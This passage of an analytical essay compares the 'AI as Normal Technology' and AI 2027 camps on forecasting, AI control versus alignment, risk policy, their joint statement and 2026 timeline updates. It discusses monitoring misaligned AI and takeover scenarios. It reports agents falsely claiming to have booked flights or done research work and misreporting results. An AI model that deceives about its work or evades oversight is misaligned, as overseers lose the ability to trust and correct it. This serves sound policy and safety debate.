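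Narayanan and Kapoor responded that this misses their argument, since they never thought biology set the limit. They argued that people forecast better when they have better polls, training and tools, including AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI working alone and people who use AI. This position is coherent, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because any improvement in AI also helps the people using it. A better test might be whether adding a person still improves the AI's forecasts. In chess, as they acknowledge, the person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

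Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor object that existing experiments measure whether people believe a claim or will give a £20 bonus to charity, which reveals little about whether AI could talk them into something dangerous. They have a point, but researchers can hardly try to talk people into doing dangerous things. In any case, the takeover in AI 2027 doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion.

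### Can control replace alignment?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe by training alone. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a criminal who wants to steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff are the best protection against phishing. They want to deal with misaligned AI in much the same way, by auditing and monitoring it, giving it only the access it needs, and using simpler, more reliable AIs to watch the capable ones. They consider deception an engineering problem. They also expect an AI that misunderstands instructions to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

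The AI 2027 authors agree that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and in their slowdown ending a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But ordinary computer security relies on the assumptions that a spam filter isn't plotting against its users and that hackers have limited resources and can't overthrow the legal system. An intelligence agency up against a hostile state can't assume such things, so it also has to worry about whether its own employees are spies. The authors think a misaligned superintelligence would be more like the hostile state, and that the best plan is to avoid making it an enemy.

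The espionage analogy only partly favours alignment, though. Intelligence agencies vet their staff, but they also restrict what each person can see, because vetting sometimes fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in control also depends on their view of superintelligence. They wrote that control is much more tractable *if* AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. If they are wrong about that, much of their case for control fails. The project assumes they are wrong, so the two sides mostly disagree about how capable AI will get.

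Grok is more useful evidence because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Its developers had instructed it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how literally it would follow the instruction, and they soon put it back online. That counts against the idea that companies will test carefully before they deploy. But Grok was a chatbot with little power to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that people would be more careful with a system that made important decisions.

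Narayanan sounded less relaxed in 2026. The original essay had predicted that people would stay in control mainly because of market forces, with help from regulation. In his keynote he said that preventing irresponsible deployment would take a lot of hard work and politics. He argued that a world where AIs own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AIs were aligned. The AI 2027 authors would presumably agree that people shouldn't hand over that much power. In their race ending, leaders do it anyway because they are afraid of losing to China.

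### Uncertain and distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that nuclear war is different because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation won't help much. They add that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of AI risk, because these estimates rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.

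The project called the distinction incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. This disagreement shows that nuclear estimates are subjective too, but it doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the forecasters all agree that the nuclear risk isn't zero.

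The authors make a stronger case that the distinction shouldn't decide policy. If a risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent, the overall risk is 5 percent, and anyone who has to act today should treat it like any other 5 percent risk. The authors also note that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

It matters whether waiting is safe. Astronomers could keep watching the asteroid YR4 because they had years before a possible impact. With COVID-19 there wasn't time to wait, which is why the project used it as an analogy. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between "growthers", who extrapolated the early spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that the extrapolation assumed too much. Waiting for proof would have been a serious mistake.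 One example can't show that alarm is usually right, and the authors also mention a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. But if AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in about a year, there may be no time to collect the evidence, whereas the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would leave plenty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to say what will come after the world they describe, and compare such a forecast to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The project guessed that this might mean a gap of 50 to 100 years and replied that even then, people should take some easy precautions, just as earlier generations could have used fewer antibiotics. This is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor do support precautions that would help in any future, including early warning systems.

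### Resilience, nonproliferation and the missing middle ground

"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. It rejects nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models. It argues that nonproliferation is nearly impossible to enforce and creates single points of failure, much as the widespread use of Windows let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s. It admits that some of its own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

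The AI 2027 authors doubted that spreading AI more widely would help governments respond quickly to a crisis. They asked whether governments could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also said that they expect the big companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, so they don't want to ban open-source AI while leaving those companies alone. When Narayanan and Kapoor cited 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024, the AI 2027 authors answered that most concerned issues such as bias and privacy. By their count in summer 2025, no law on catastrophic misalignment had passed.

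In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but wanted "extraordinary" government action on AI risks. They defended resilience instead. They objected most to restrictions that respond to harms nobody has demonstrated, fall on people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They argued that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly and worked as well as it did only because enriched uranium is hard to get. They were fairly tolerant of milder steps such as voluntary testing before release. They conceded that slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI.

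Thompson's position looks like a middle ground, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said in the September guide was surprisingly hard to find. They see their view and AI 2027 as different accounts of how technology affects society, and think that anyone who mixes them risks contradiction. For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. But they also acknowledge in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that someone could coherently accept one and reject the other. So a person can believe that AI will transform the economy slowly and still worry about what a few companies or attackers might do with it.

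The two camps are closer on policy. Both want transparency from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and by September the two sides were working on a joint statement. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about what to do when policies conflict, because the project wants governments to give much more weight to the possibility that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

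## What did the two camps agree on, and how have their shared forecasts fared?

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it on its blog on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. It lists eleven points of agreement, five about how AI will develop and six about policy.

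### Normal until strong AGI

Both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Most of the essay depends on this distinction between AI before and after strong AGI. Both camps use the term to mean something like "humans in the cloud": AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. These systems could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

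Until then, the authors expect people to move to other tasks when AI automates their current ones, and industries to hand over work slowly as they come to trust the AIs and build the tools to use them. Even in AI research, they expect that automating one part of the process will leave another as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up, "but not dramatically so". This is close to Newman's argument from Amdahl's law, which the AI 2027 authors accept for the period before strong AGI. They add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all.

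Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about strong AGI is partly true by definition. If an AI adapts as well as the best people do, it can also switch to new tasks as well as they can, so workers can no longer escape automation by moving to new tasks, as they usually do. Still, the concession makes their thesis falsifiable, because they accept that if strong AGI arrives and spreads within the decade, their framework has failed or is no longer useful.

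The two camps disagree about whether a company could build strong AGI in the laboratory. The AI 2027 authors think this will more likely than not happen within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AIs fully automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is AGI depends on its environment as well as the system itself. They don't think developers can reach AGI by, for example, scaling up language models, and they expect it to require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. If AGI came gradually this way, their framework might still be helpful, though they think the endpoint is too distant to foresee or plan for.

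A reader commenting on the essay asked whether this feedback would be scarce, given how many sensors, AI products and online interactions already exist. The reader also asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor thought it extremely unlikely that an AI could learn complex travel booking from 10 examples instead of 10,000. This second question is a good one, because an AI that learned that efficiently would still need feedback from the world but might not need to wait long for it.

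The camps also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work, with people controlling the AIs and deciding how to use them. The AI 2027 authors expect AI to quickly become more important than any other technology.

### High scores and everyday failures

The authors predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon "saturate", meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on every task in them. They called it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do this for all the capability benchmarks in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. By December 2026, models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the forecast is doing well, though the dated part of it was cautious.

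The two camps disagreed about what benchmark saturation would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, so a model could fix isolated software bugs better than any programmer and still be unable to do a programmer's job. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 authors think the gap between benchmark performance and real work is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close companies are to automating AI research.

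Both camps also thought AI might still fail at simple tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight, but wouldn't book one to London by accident. An AI might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then lie that it had. The example was plausible, since *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) had reported a month earlier that agents misused credit cards in flight-booking tests.

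A year later, such failures are still common. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kapoor and Narayanan had proposed this kind of measurement, which separates reliability from accuracy, in February (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

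Small error rates matter because everyday jobs have many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of completing four steps without an error but only a 54 percent chance of completing twenty. This overstates the problem because agents can catch some of their own mistakes, but results on longer tasks are also mixed. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that the OpenClaw Foundation tested agents on 100 everyday tasks with short instructions and messy folders of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Even agents using the leading models failed to fully complete four in ten tasks on average. The research group Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects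 of its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

These results fit the joint forecast but can't confirm it, because it was about 2029. The AI 2027 authors thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

### Discoveries came early

One shared forecast has already failed. Both camps expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AIs unable to "independently discover new science".

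In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Many results in computer science had assumed that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, which the algorithm refutes. Kelly and colleagues mention other mathematical work from 2026, including AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. Both camps' forecasts were too conservative here by more than two years.

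However, computers can check proofs, and AI has done much worse on work they can't check. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test built with scientists at US national laboratories, who supplied unpublished ideas for following up a paper and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The topics ranged from quantum computing to plasma physics. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

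So these results don't show that AI can now do science in general. But the authors made no exception for mathematics, and their joint essay gave readers little reason to expect famous results from AI in 2026.

### The changing dates

When they wrote the joint essay, all the authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". Their later forecasts mostly concern other milestones:

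- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the three to strong AGI.

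The dates below are medians, except in the last row.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Larsen: 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Larsen: 2033 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Brendan Halstead: January 2029 |
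| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025, partly because the authors improved their model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, mainly because it represented the automation of AI research differently. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

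Kokotajlo and his colleagues then began moving their dates earlier. In April, they cited faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He now required an 80 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person one year, down from three.

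By August the team preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. His overall median in the table is earlier because it combines several methods.

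The starting uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and one of 4 gives autumn 2027. The ranges around the medians are also wide. Lifland gave an 80 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

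The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

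That largely undermines the joint expectation that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. It also weakens the claim that research would speed up only modestly before it arrived, although a factor of 1.7 is still far below the scenario's later multipliers. But the new forecast relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The authors wrote the update quickly and could not firmly explain why their model had been so wrong. The acceleration is a good reason to take 2027 seriously again, but the forecasts moved so much in a year that they could easily move back.

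### The missing metrics

At the end of the joint essay, its authors said they were working together on metrics that would help show, ahead of time, whether the world was heading towards AI 2027 or towards AI as a normal technology. They do not appear to have published any by December 2026. Instead, each camp has developed its own measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan's project, CRUX, runs what they call open-world evaluations. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes these as small sets of long, messy, real-world tasks that people grade by methods such as reading the agent's logs. One example is Carlini's experiment, in which Claude agents built a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can both overstate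 and understate what AI can do in practice, because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. The paper's 18 authors include Steve Newman but none of the AI 2027 authors.

In the most relevant of these tests, agents tried to answer the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the agents proposed some impressive directions, then dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

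This is better evidence about research judgement than a benchmark score, but it has weaknesses, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The team is also known for its position on self-improvement, and would like to include "adversarial collaborators" next time, for which the AI 2027 authors would be natural candidates. The test is also becoming outdated. According to R&D World, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

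Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit, STABL, that will repeat such tests regularly. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, appeared on the same day as the AI Futures Project's November update. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect fast progress on the checkable tasks, such as making AI systems more efficient, but don't think this will lead to explosive progress. According to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan had told a conference in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

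So both camps can explain most of what happened in 2026. A company could speed up its research 1.7-fold by automating the parts whose results can be checked, even while its models lacked the judgement to choose a good question. The AI 2027 authors now expect AI to automate the rest of the research within about a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't. The 2025 workshop failed to find a strong near-term disagreement like this one. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether a superhuman AI researcher exists, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice.

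According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. Agents that fail to finish four in ten everyday tasks probably don't meet that standard.

### Policies for either future

The six policy points are meant to make sense whichever camp is right. The authors agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one so much power that misalignment would cause a catastrophe. Current AIs shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and whistleblowers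 should have stronger protection. Buterin also supports transparency rules. The authors want governments to hire more technical experts, and they welcome the spread of useful AI products through the economy, partly because defenders can learn to use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a secret intelligence explosion would get far, but they also agree that rapid, hidden progress would be dangerous, so information about capabilities, safety incidents and alignment methods should reach the public quickly. The events of 2026 support the case for disclosure. One method in the November forecast extrapolates a graph that Anthropic had published, showing how much of the company's research and development AI was doing. Without such disclosures, outsiders would be much less likely to notice an acceleration.

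Even the firmly worded points of agreement have limits. The AI 2027 authors think people might eventually hand important decisions to AIs that have proved trustworthy, and they still consider alignment essential for strong AGI. The essay also leaves out the policies the camps were most likely to disagree about, including licensing, restrictions on open models and a pause in development.

By November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors had called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticized treating slower progress in AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They granted that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, but want resilience to be central.
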